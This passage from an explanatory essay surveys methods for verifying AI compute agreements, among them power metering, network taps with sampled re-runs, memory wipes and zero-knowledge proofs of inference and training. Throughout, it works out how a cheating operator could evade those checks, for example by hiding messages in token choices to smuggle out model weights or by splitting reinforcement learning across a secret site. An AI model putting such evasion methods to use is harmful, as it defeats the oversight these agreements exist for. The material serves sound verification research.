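The verifier can reduce the limit by re-running the declared work on its own hardware. It can then measure how much energy each operation should use, instead of accepting the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The table shows the effect of this and of two further assumptions, each added to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
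|---|---|
| The total energy and the format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under the same conditions | 34% |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those measured in parts of a real language model | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never as low as a cold card's | 5.9% |

The lowest figure, 0.059, depends on every row. Re-running the work also helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed and voltage. A higher voltage makes each operation use more energy, by a factor of up to about 1.5 over the usual range. If the operator could vary the voltage unnoticed, the limit would stay at about 1 even after the re-run. A power meter can't measure the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for doing so is ready for use. They suggest an antenna beside the rack as one possibility, because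 a circuit gives off radio waves at its switching frequency.

They also assume that the verifier's chips match the operator's to within 0.05 pJ per operation. Four A100s differed by 2–3%, which supports the assumption for chips of the same model. With a mismatch of 0.2 pJ, which might be realistic for chips from different manufacturers, the figure in the second row would rise from 34% to about 54%.

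Even 5.9% may be too much for an agreement on large training runs, because in Shavit's example a forbidden run fitted into 4% of an operator's annual chip time. The comparison is rough, since Shavit considered a fleet of 100,000 chips while Kimpson and colleagues measured single cards. They give no limit for a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

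A facility meter would probably give a looser limit, because it includes cooling and losses in the power supply. At Meta's data centre, each main switchboard is rated for about 3 MW, and the planners set aside 300 kW of that for cooling and other mechanical systems. Ardestani and colleagues report that the mechanical systems use more power in summer and sometimes exceed the planned amount. Unless the verifier meters the cooling separately, it would have to allow for this variation, and the operator could use the allowance for hidden work.

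### Detecting a run and measuring its size

The same three researchers found that power measurements are good at exposing training but poor at setting a limit on how much computing could be hidden. These results are compatible because they depend on different features of the power trace. The tracker uses the pattern of rises and falls in power, while the limit on hidden computing depends only on the total energy. Two jobs can use the same energy over an hour even if one draws steady power and the other's power rises and falls every second.

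The tracker might therefore catch an operator who passed the energy check but used spare energy for a synchronised training run across thousands of chips. It might miss secret inference, which would lack the rhythm of synchronised training, and it might also miss training without regular synchronisation. In one set of simulations, an irregular run of this kind was the hardest to recognise, and two of the three classifiers caught only 47% and 59% of its traces.

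The tracker also cannot measure how much computing a run has used. If an agreement bans large training runs at a particular site, finding the rhythm of one may be enough to start an investigation. But if the agreement permits training up to a cap, honest operators' runs will have rhythms too, and the verifier must work out which run each rhythm belongs to and how large that run is. Kimpson and colleagues say this would require the energy measurement, which gives only a loose limit. To enforce a cap, a verifier would need a more direct way to check what the chips computed.

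## Can a verifier record the work and run samples of it again?

The most direct way to find out what a chip computed is to repeat the computation and compare the results, but repeating everything would take a second data centre. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes re-running only a sample. Devices on the cables would fingerprint all the data going in and out of a group of chips, the operator would store the data itself, and the verifier would later pick a few records at random for re-running. Cankaya presents the proposal as a working draft and invites experts to find mistakes in it.

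### From a user's question to a verdict

When a user sends a question to a model running in one pod, the question arrives and the answer leaves over the same network cable. A network tap copies the passing data and computes a hash of each group of packets, without distinguishing answers from software updates or engineers' logins. It sends the verifier only the hashes. Each hash is a commitment, so if the operator later swaps in different data, that data will not match the hash the verifier holds.

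A glass splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the verifier's device is not leaking secrets. The operator also keeps a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the operator has to provide both prompts. Re-running them on the declared model should give the same 150 packets and therefore the same hash.

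The verifier can choose its samples months later. The operator then feeds the stored data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre. These computers check the data against the hash, re-run the work, test whether the agreement allows it, and output only a short verdict. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and somebody has to investigate. The verifier can also re-check old records with better software, so a cheater has to fool future checks as well as current ones.

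Storing these records is affordable. The Oxford paper considers 100,000 GPUs that together produce 200 million tokens per second. A year of their output takes up 1.26 million terabytes, mostly because the usual format adds about 200 bytes to each token. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, and compression would make storage much cheaper. Each hash needs to cover at least about seven tokens. Otherwise, the verifier could recover the words within a month by hashing likely phrases until one matched.

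### Why training does not fit in the record

Once the weights and code are fixed, a model's answer depends only on the prompt and the random numbers that the program uses to choose among likely tokens. The operator can generate those numbers from a recorded seed. At two bytes per token, a conversation of a million tokens takes only 2 megabytes (MB). Anyone with the same weights and code could reproduce the answers from that file and the seed with a modest amount of computing.

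*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) calls this property compartmentalisation. It argues that inference naturally has the property and that frontier training cannot have it. Its protocols check whether a data centre's work is compartmentalised without making the developer reveal confidential information.

Suppose the verifier allows each record 2 MB of input and the computing needed to read a million tokens. The weights from a training run on a trillion tokens depend on all of them, so reproducing the weights takes about 2 terabytes (TB) of text, a million times the allowance. It also takes about three million times the allowed arithmetic, because training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it.

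If the operator cut the run into pieces the size of a conversation, the input to each piece would have to include the current training state. This is because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, which differ from the fixed ones. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the training state would take up 5 to 11 TB at 8 to 16 bytes per weight, which is millions of times the allowance. The paper argues that even a training method designed to beat the protocols could not get a frontier run past them.

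The argument is weaker for small-scale training. The training state for a LoRA adapter with ten million added weights takes up only 80 to 160 MB, or 40 to 80 times the 2 MB allowance. A verifier might also have to allow more for some permitted work, such as an AI agent that keeps files for weeks, which would narrow the gap further.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A GPU adds up thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one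 the model outputs, and with it the rest of the answer.

One solution is to accept small differences between the original run and the rerun. DiFR, a method that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, tests statistically whether a recorded answer came from the declared model. The verifier already has the answer, so it can pass the whole text through the model in one parallel step instead of generating it token by token. Cankaya notes that the test can reveal a change in number format, or any other change that affects the numbers at least as much.

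Any tolerance leaves some room to cheat. Where an honest machine could have produced either of two tokens, the operator can choose between them deliberately, and a long series of such choices can carry a hidden message. An unchecked token could carry about 17 bits. Using results from Rinberg and colleagues (2025) for a model with 30 billion weights, the Oxford paper estimates that checking by re-running reduces this to about 0.1 bits, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this still allows

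200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second, or 5 MB/s.

At that speed, an operator could smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is serving at full capacity and the operator controls all the answers.

For one pod of 72 chips, the hidden channel carries 1.8 kilobytes per second, about 1/550 of what a traffic cap of 1 MB/s would allow. Taps around every pod would therefore restrict training across pods far more than such a cap. But the Oxford design puts the taps around the whole data centre, so the chips inside could still train together at full speed, and the taps would only make it hard to get the result out.

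### Matching every bit

The other solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly with two standard inference programs, mostly on texts of about 10,000 tokens. The results were identical to the last bit as long as the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of the work among chips stayed the same. Changing the individual card or the content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The only real randomness came from a few routines for models with weights stored as integers. In these routines, parallel processes add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Using a different routine for the same kind of model removed the randomness.

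Only the batch size keeps changing while a model is running, so the operator would have to log one extra number for each pass through the model. An alternative is to make the result independent of batch size. Cankaya reports that a method for doing this from the company Thinking Machines Lab reduced output by about 20%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says its own version reduces output very little.

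The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, and it exactly predicted the intermediate results of a model with four billion weights. Most tests covered individual parts of the model, but one covered a complete pass. The program is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not optimised it for speed. The tests covered only inference, so they do not show that a verifier could reproduce declared training runs equally well.

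Exact matching would also make software updates more burdensome. A major update to the software libraries changed the model's intermediate results by 1–5%, so the cluster re-running the work would need every library version the operator had used since the oldest record it might have to check.

### How many records to check

The formula behind Shavit's inspections also works for records. If a share f of them is false, the chance that n random re-runs include at least one false record is

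1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For small f, the verifier needs about 3/f samples for a 95% chance. The table applies this to Cankaya's example of 200,000 GPUs that handle 17 billion requests a day.

| Share of records that are false | False records per day | Samples for a 95% chance of a catch | Share of requests re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 million | 300 | 1 in 57 million |
| 0.1% | 17 million | 3,000 | 1 in 5.7 million |
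| 0.01% | 1.7 million | 30,000 | 1 in 570,000 |

The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, so checking a large one takes relatively little computing. Even if re-running a request took a thousand times as much computing as the original, 30,000 samples a day would use less than 0.2% of the computing in this example. 74 samples would be enough to catch a forbidden run that used 4% of the chip time, as in Shavit's example, if the verifier chose the samples in proportion to chip time and the operator had covered the run with false records.

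False alarms matter more as the number of samples grows. If 0.01% of honest records failed the check, an audit of 30,000 would produce about three failures on average even if nobody cheated. Exact matching should reduce false alarms, but software bugs or stray radiation flipping a bit in a chip can still cause them. Cankaya points out that the verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, but the checks won't deter anyone if it accepts every excuse. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

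### Work that never crosses a tap

An operator could also leave the forbidden run out of the records. Every record would then be true, so rerunning any number of samples would not reveal the omitted run. To rule this out, the verifier has to show that the chips had no spare time or memory for it.

Compute accounting checks whether the declared work explains how the chips spent their time. The verifier re-runs a sample to estimate how much computing the declared work needed, then compares the total with what the chips could have done. Cankaya suggests simulating how the declared work would occupy the chips' memory and arithmetic units, then comparing the simulation with the number of tokens produced. But user demand rises and falls, so chips can be idle without any violation. If declared work accounts for 60% of the chip time, the remaining 40% is ten times what Shavit's forbidden run needs.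 Scher and Thiergart say that, for most ways of classifying work, it is not trivial to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

An operator could also hide extra work in the same batch as users' requests. Exact matching can help, because a false batch size often changes the rounding. But when Cankaya's test models read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size did not affect the results, so a verifier would not see this change in rounding for long prompts.

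Memory wiping removes data that the chips could keep from one hour to the next. The memory test by Monfared and colleagues left part of the chip's memory free, and memory wiping extends that test to all the memory in a machine. If the machine can return whichever random-looking values the verifier asks for, it has no room left for a secret training run. The verifier can then have the operator reload only approved weights.

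The machine must not be able to recalculate a missing value in time to answer the verifier. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes preventing this by making each value depend on earlier ones. Recalculating one takes at least 65,536 steps, and the processor in Amodo's test could do only about 40,900 in the millisecond it had to answer. Preparing such data is slow because the machine has to calculate many more values than it stores. Filling 130 gibibytes (GiB) as a single block would take about 61 hours, but dividing the memory into smaller blocks greatly reduces this time. From tests on H200 hardware, Amodo estimates that a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 accelerators would need about 43 minutes.

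That estimate leaves out the disks. Amodo's test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s but averaged about 160 MiB/s over a full terabyte, so wiping the 15 TB of disks in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. The obvious solution is to keep the disks outside the pod, and Amodo plans to look at data-centre designs that allow this. Amodo also aims to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, because the machine still needs some working software during the wipe.

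If the disks are kept elsewhere, a daily wipe would take about 3% of a pod's time. An operator training secretly inside the pod would have to get each day's progress out before the wipe. For a pod of 72 chips, the hidden channel in the answers carries about 156 MB per day. The weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 take up 1.34 TB, about 8,600 times as much. The combination therefore looks strong against training large models one pod at a time, which a traffic cap does not stop. It is weaker against LoRA, since an adapter with ten million weights takes up only 20 MB. Bringing the saved progress back in would probably be easier than getting it out, because the Oxford design doesn't limit what an operator can hide in prompts.

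All of this assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables. In MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, Cankaya warns that an operator could smuggle data out by other routes even if the taps covered every optical fibre. Cankaya considers radio signals and the power lines the most serious of these routes, and proposes blocking them with enclosures, filters and jamming. Sensors would monitor for suspicious signals, and cameras or guards would watch who enters the building and which machines they touch.

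Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but does not expect to stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, leaking 1 TB would take about 250 years. An operator could also signal by faking hardware failures, but the Oxford paper estimates that at the normal failure rate of 200,000 GPUs this would carry only about a kilobit per day. The defences are not ready for wide use. Workers now assemble and test the best power-line filters mostly by hand, in small numbers, and nobody has shown that the proposed jamming works in a data centre.

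### The taps built so far

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo Design in 2026 built prototypes of physical taps. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of how fast devices can hash traffic on a link that carries 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), using artificial traffic from a second machine. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when the packets held 1,500 bytes or more, but not when they held 512 bytes or less. A network card with its own processors would take up much less space than a server on every link, but it managed only about 162 Gbit/s.

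Small packets could be a problem, because streamed answers with one token per packet use only around 200 bytes for each. The operator could put more tokens in each packet, or the verifier could divide the traffic among several taps. The total traffic is manageable, since the Oxford paper estimates that 100,000 GPUs would send out about 320 Gbit/s even with one token per packet.

Choosing a hash function is harder. The two types that kept up with 1,500-byte packets use a secret key, and an operator who knew the key might be able to produce false data with a matching hash. But the operator needs the key to recompute the hashes and check that the tap is not leaking. BLAKE3 needs no key but kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. Amodo plans to try chips with circuits programmed for this one task, which might solve the problem.

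Besides hashing, the Oxford device would overwrite the free fields in packet headers with random numbers that both sides helped to generate, and release packets on a fixed schedule. This is because headers and the exact timing of packets can also carry hidden messages. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans traffic in this way, but they assumed that one party would own and trust it. The Oxford team has only simulated its version, at about 39 megabits per second, and expects that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

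Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of taps on the links to the outside world at less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Optical taps on the much faster internal links would cost about 0.2–1.5%, even if they recorded only random samples. These figures are estimates, since nobody has fitted such a system to a working data centre. Many of the links inside a rack are copper, whose signals a simple splitter cannot copy, and Cankaya expects suitable devices to need at least a year of development before manufacture. The internal links would matter more under an agreement that permits some training, because the operator would have to account for gradients and saved weights as well as users' text.

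### Who would run the re-running cluster

Shavit would re-run the samples on hardware that both sides trust, as would Scher and Thiergart. Cankaya doubts that two rival states could ever agree on such hardware. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a backdoor in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This change is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

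Cankaya therefore suggests at least three small clusters with different hardware and software: one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All would sit inside the operator's data centre, cut off from every network, and might fill only three racks. Each would receive the same data and re-run the same work, and they would release a verdict only if they all agreed. The rival states would then have to trust only their own computers and a few simple optical parts that both could inspect.

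A country that doesn't make its own advanced chips might not trust even its own cluster if the accelerators came from a company in the rival state. Cankaya proposes a small, simple device, built by the verifier, that would let the country use these accelerators without trusting them. The device would give the accelerator the prompt and the model but not the operator's recorded answer, then compare the two answers itself. A rigged accelerator would have to match the recorded answer without seeing it. However, the operator supplies the prompt and might be able to hide the answer in it.

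Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a version that re-runs the work on an isolated copy of the operator's own system and has a device the verifier controls make additional, less exact checks. This would make it easier to match the original arithmetic, but the verifier would rely more on the operator's technology.

The operator also takes a risk, because the verifier's computers would handle the operator's model weights and customer data. A rigged computer could leak one bit each time it deliberately gave a wrong verdict and blocked the result, so the two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya thinks that a leak of even a few bits from these clusters could matter, and that guarding them would be harder with one set in every data centre than with a few shared sites. But using shared sites would mean sending the secret data out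 of the data centre. If zero-knowledge proofs come to need little enough computation, Cankaya would use them instead of the clusters, so that the verifier's computers would not have to handle the operator's data.

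## Can cryptographic proofs take the place of re-running the work?

A verifier that re-runs samples of recorded work needs computers that can handle the operator's weights, and two rival states may never agree on whose computers to use. A zero-knowledge proof of inference would avoid this problem. The operator publishes a commitment to a model's weights, runs the model, and returns the answer with a file proving that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the file on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights.

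In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that does this for a model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs mainly as a way for users to confirm which model answered them, but adds that they could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

### How the operator proves an answer

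Checking a proof has to be much cheaper than repeating the work, so proof systems rely on random tests. Suppose the operator says that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C, and each matrix has n rows and n columns. Repeating the calculation in the standard way takes n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of n numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

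This takes only 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million instead of a trillion. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number p, so that numbers wrap round to zero at p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. FlashProve's prime is close to 2⁶⁴, so one such test would miss an error less than once in ten billion billion tries.

In this simple test, the verifier still sees all three matrices. In a full proof, the operator commits to the weights and the intermediate results, then derives the random numbers from a hash of those commitments. Changing a result would change the random numbers, so the operator cannot tailor a false result to the test. An error-correcting code spreads any false value across the committed data, so the operator has to reveal only a few small pieces of it. Random masking keeps those pieces from revealing the weights.

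The method needs exact whole numbers, but AI chips normally use floating-point numbers and round their results. FlashProve therefore proves the output of an integer version of the model, which uses lookup tables for steps other than multiplication and addition.

### How far the cost has fallen

ZKML, a system from 2024, took about an hour to prove one run of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that zkLLM, also from 2024, took just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. In June 2026, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* described such systems as early-stage infrastructure that could not yet replace ordinary high-speed serving.

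Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. On a single H100, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second with 24 requests at once and 17 per second with one (Razzaq 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The only other system to prove Maverick's output, an earlier one, needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds of GPU time for 1,000 tokens, more than 5,000 times less, though the two tests may have used different hardware.

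Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the other time and storage requirements. A commitment to the weights takes the operator about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a single processor thread can check it in 21 seconds. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model with ordinary serving software.

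*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a request as to serve it. Proving a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights.

### What FlashProve checks

The FlashProve team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones except with negligible probability, and keeps the weights secret. The team also built a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the faster everyday verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are separate versions, and that the team does not promise that they match. Nobody has formally verified the program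 that produces the proofs. A bug there could not make a sound verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak the weights.

By default, a valid FlashProve proof also covers only a single token, confirming that the model ranks it as the most likely to come next. Solberg reports that an optional mode checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard. Companies usually have their models pick at random among the likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that random choice. It also accepts an answer that the operator has cut short as if it were a complete, shorter answer.

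Unchecked token choices matter for an agreement on training because an operator can use them to smuggle data out. Re-running the work makes this much harder. FlashProve's default mode could not replace re-running for this purpose, because it leaves most of the answer unchecked. Solberg's system could come closer, because it covers every token, the random choices and the point at which the answer stops.

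### Proving only a sample

If proving an answer takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, an operator proving every answer would need 72 chips making proofs for each chip serving users. But a verifier can ask for proofs of a random sample, just as it can re-run a sample.

In Cankaya's example of 200,000 GPUs handling 17 billion requests a day, 30,000 random samples gave a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.01% of its records. If each request is about 1,000 tokens long and the model is similar to Maverick, one H100 can prove about 9,400 requests a day. Four H100s would then be enough to prove the daily sample, and eight processor threads could check the proofs. One commitment to the weights would last about a year and a half. (With Solberg's system, the same sample would expose a secret model within a day.)

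This makes the amount of computing needed look much less important than it did a few years ago. However, the proofs would replace only the re-running clusters. The operator must still commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, so the network taps and stored hashes would have to stay. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens also rules out most long conversations and a lot of work by AI agents. Solberg's system handled 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, but with a much smaller model.

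A more awkward problem is that the proof covers the integer version of the model, which may not be the version that served the user. In FlashProve, the integer model's most likely token differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If an honest operator served the original and the verifier required a match, checking 30,000 samples a day would produce between 2,000 and 2,800 failures.

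The operator could avoid this by serving the integer version to users. That might be acceptable, because Solberg's integer versions of two models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But companies would have to change how they run their models, which they have so far been reluctant to do for verification.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the serving software unchanged. The operator records the model's actual floating-point results and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct to within normal rounding error. A hash determines the random choice, so an operator could keep trying until it got a favourable selection. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half the work were wrong, 105 samples would miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, which gives about one chance in two trillion over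 all the attempts.

The weakness is in the threshold, because at Song's default settings an operator could skip just under half of the computing for every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 6.6 times as many samples. This approach is also well behind FlashProve in scale. The largest model for which Song reports a complete timing has 0.6 billion weights, and its proof took 450 seconds.

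### Proofs about training

An agreement that permits some training would also need proofs about training runs. Early methods relied on re-running parts of the training rather than on zero-knowledge cryptography. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the weights at intervals, and the verifier re-runs some of the training between saves to check that it leads to the next saved weights. Proof-of-training-data extends this to check which data the trainer used, and Shavit's training transcripts use the same idea. The verifier has to see the data and the weights, and because of rounding it often has to accept a near match, which leaves some room for cheating.

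Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the data and weights secret, but training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight update. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA as the first system to prove these steps for LoRA fine-tuning. On a model with 13 billion weights, proving one update took about 250 seconds, so a thousand updates would take nearly three days. For full training, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the computation required by about 500,000.

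In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that proves a few random pieces of a training run instead of all of it, which avoids most of the proving work. They expect it to slow training by only 2–10%.

Before training starts, the operator commits to the model's design, its initial weights and the training data. During the run, the chips compute fingerprints of six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the operator publishes these fingerprints. Taps on the cables between machines also fingerprint the traffic. Without the taps, an operator could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place.

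The verifier then picks a step at random. The operator loads the weights it saved for that step and repeats the calculation on its own chips. A proof program takes the results as secret input, confirms that they match the published fingerprints, and tests randomly chosen multiplications using the chip's own 16-bit rounding rules. The verifier learns only that the step was correct. Because the operator can prove that it re-ran its own work honestly, nobody has to build a cluster that both sides trust.

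Most of the expected slowdown comes from forcing the chips to round the same way every time. In tests on eight H100s with a model of seven billion weights, this slowed the work by 1.6–8.2%. The fingerprints should add another 0.5–1.5%. Together, these would add $2–10 million to a run costing $100 million, not counting the cost of making the proofs. The figures for large runs are estimates, since nobody has built the system.

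Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps of a model with 405 billion weights takes 81 TB. That much storage is cheap, but at ten seconds per step it covers only the last 17 minutes of training. To answer a question about an earlier step, the operator would have to keep far more data or repeat part of the run from a saved checkpoint.

The paper estimates that a working proof of concept is about 36 months away and lists thirteen open problems. The central engineering problem, according to the paper, is matching the numbers inside the model to the packets that cross the cables. Another is the traffic inside each machine, which the taps cannot capture. When engineers split a single layer among chips, current ways of making that traffic repeatable cut its speed by 64–89%, so the design needs new software for this case.

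The design also covers only the first stage of training, and only for models that use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Maverick. This is a large gap because both are common in today's strongest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the design could be extended to cover them without being replaced.

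If it worked, the operator could prove throughout a run that the total computing so far was below an agreed cap. That would be much more precise than the estimates from a power meter. But it would apply only to runs that the operator had declared.

### Work that nobody has to prove

Proofs show that the operator did the work it declared. They do not show that its chips did nothing else.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, of which 90,000 serve users. The operator proves every answer it gives, and the verifier checks all the proofs and finds no errors. The other 10,000 chips gave no answers, so the proofs don't cover them. The verifier would receive the same proofs whether those chips were idle or training. At full speed, they could complete the trillion-weight run in Shavit's example in about five months.

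Razzaq says one use Anthropic has in mind is letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. A proof could support such a check, but only for the share of the hardware's time spent producing the proven answers.

A proof doesn't identify the chips that did the work either. Song states that a proof in FlashProve-Next shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU produced it. An operator could compute the answers at a hidden site and use the declared chips for training. The proofs would not reveal this, though taps might expose the answers coming in from outside.

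The verifier could estimate how much chip time the proven answers needed and treat the rest as suspicious, but a valid proof may overstate the work. A commitment fixes the model's weights without showing that the model is useful. An operator could commit to weights that let a chip skip most of the arithmetic, and the verifier would credit the operator with computation that never happened. Comparing the commitment with that of a model that outsiders have tested would prevent this particular trick.

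Other attacks can work with a genuine model. Song describes one that blanks out part of the intermediate results. It could save about 70% of the computing needed to read a prompt, while the system's checks would count only about 4% of the work as wrong. Its effect on the quality of the answers is unknown. Song considers the attack too exotic to defend against, which is reasonable if the cheater is a company trying to save money, but less so if it is a state trying to free up chips.

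Proof-of-useful-work is meant to measure computing directly. A chip does a real job, such as multiplying the matrices in a model, and produces evidence that it performed at least a certain number of operations. This gives only a lower bound, but limiting hidden training requires an upper bound on everything else the chip did. If the proof accounts for 40% of a chip's advertised speed, the other 60% could have gone to hidden work, or the chip could have been waiting for data from memory, as chips often do when generating text. The verifier can rule out hidden work only if the proven amount is close to the most the chip could do in practice, and serving users rarely keeps a chip that busy.

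*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May 2026 at which researchers discussed memory wiping alongside zero-knowledge proofs. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposed using proofs of memory erasure as a foundation for showing what a data centre is doing. A verifier could then use proofs of inference to check the declared work, and memory wipes to limit what the same chips could carry over from one day to the next. The verifier would still have to find any undeclared chips.

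## Is the difference between training and inference the right one to check?

Network taps, power meters and proofs can help a verifier tell whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. An agreement built on that distinction assumes that a company that stops training will also stop making its models much better. Reinforcement learning is the main reason to doubt this. To learn programming, for example, a model attempts thousands of problems, a program scores the attempts, and the chips then change the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it takes most of the computing.

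Under a rule that bans only training, an operator could therefore generate attempts all day in an inspected data centre without breaking the agreement there, as long as it updated the weights somewhere else.

### Updates at a secret site

Joshua Clymer considers this case in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, the source of the suggested traffic cap of 100 kB/s per rack. In the example, 95% of a developer's computing is under verification and the other 5% is in secret data centres. A gap of that size is plausible because intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%, and Clymer expects chips to be only somewhat easier to count. The declared chips generate attempts, and the secret ones calculate the updates and send back new weights.

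The secret 5% of the chips could keep up with the declared 95% by training on only a small share of the tokens those chips generate. Generating a token takes two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. For each token that the declared chips generate, the secret ones have time for about 2 × 5/95 ≈ 0.105 operations per weight, so they can train on 0.105/6, or about 1.8%, of the tokens. The true share is probably higher, because chips use their arithmetic units less efficiently when they generate text. The other tokens would go unused, but most attempts teach a model very little. Clymer cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning progresses at a similar rate when it uses only the most informative 5% of attempts.

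The example also includes a verifier who re-runs samples of the output on the declared model. A model undergoing reinforcement learning keeps changing, so its attempts would not match, and the operator has to smuggle them out. Even honest outputs don't match perfectly when re-run, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches. Clymer puts the tolerance of current prototypes at about 1% of outputs. That would let the operator pass off the best 1% of attempts as ordinary error, and the secret site could not have used many more.

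New weights have to travel the other way. Clymer assumes a 100-gigabyte model that divides into 32 independent parts of about 3 gigabytes each. One part takes about eight hours to arrive under a 100 kB/s cap. Developers now refresh the weights every few minutes during reinforcement learning, but Clymer cites evidence that long delays do little harm. Refreshes are also already less frequent when models attempt longer tasks.

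After about a week of research, Clymer concluded that under the existing prototypes "training would hardly slow at all", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The same essay mentions a published test in which results began to get worse when the model learned from one attempt in sixteen, and the smuggling scheme allows only one in a hundred. The conclusion also depends heavily on the 3-gigabyte parts. The full weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take 155 days to arrive at 100 kB/s. An operator could instead send a 20-megabyte LoRA adapter in just over three minutes, but that would limit what the model could learn. The scheme has only been worked out on paper, and a developer who tried it might lose a good deal of speed, but it still shows that a cheater could use the inspected chips for most of the work.

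### Closing the gap

Clymer proposes three measures and thinks that any one of them would probably make this kind of training impractical with current algorithms.

The verifier could account for more than 95% of the declared chips' computing or memory. The operator would then have less than 5% left for secret attempts, and would gain little over using the secret site alone. The energy check by Kimpson and colleagues comes fairly close, leaving at most 5.9% of one A100's capacity unexplained, but only when every assumption favours the verifier.

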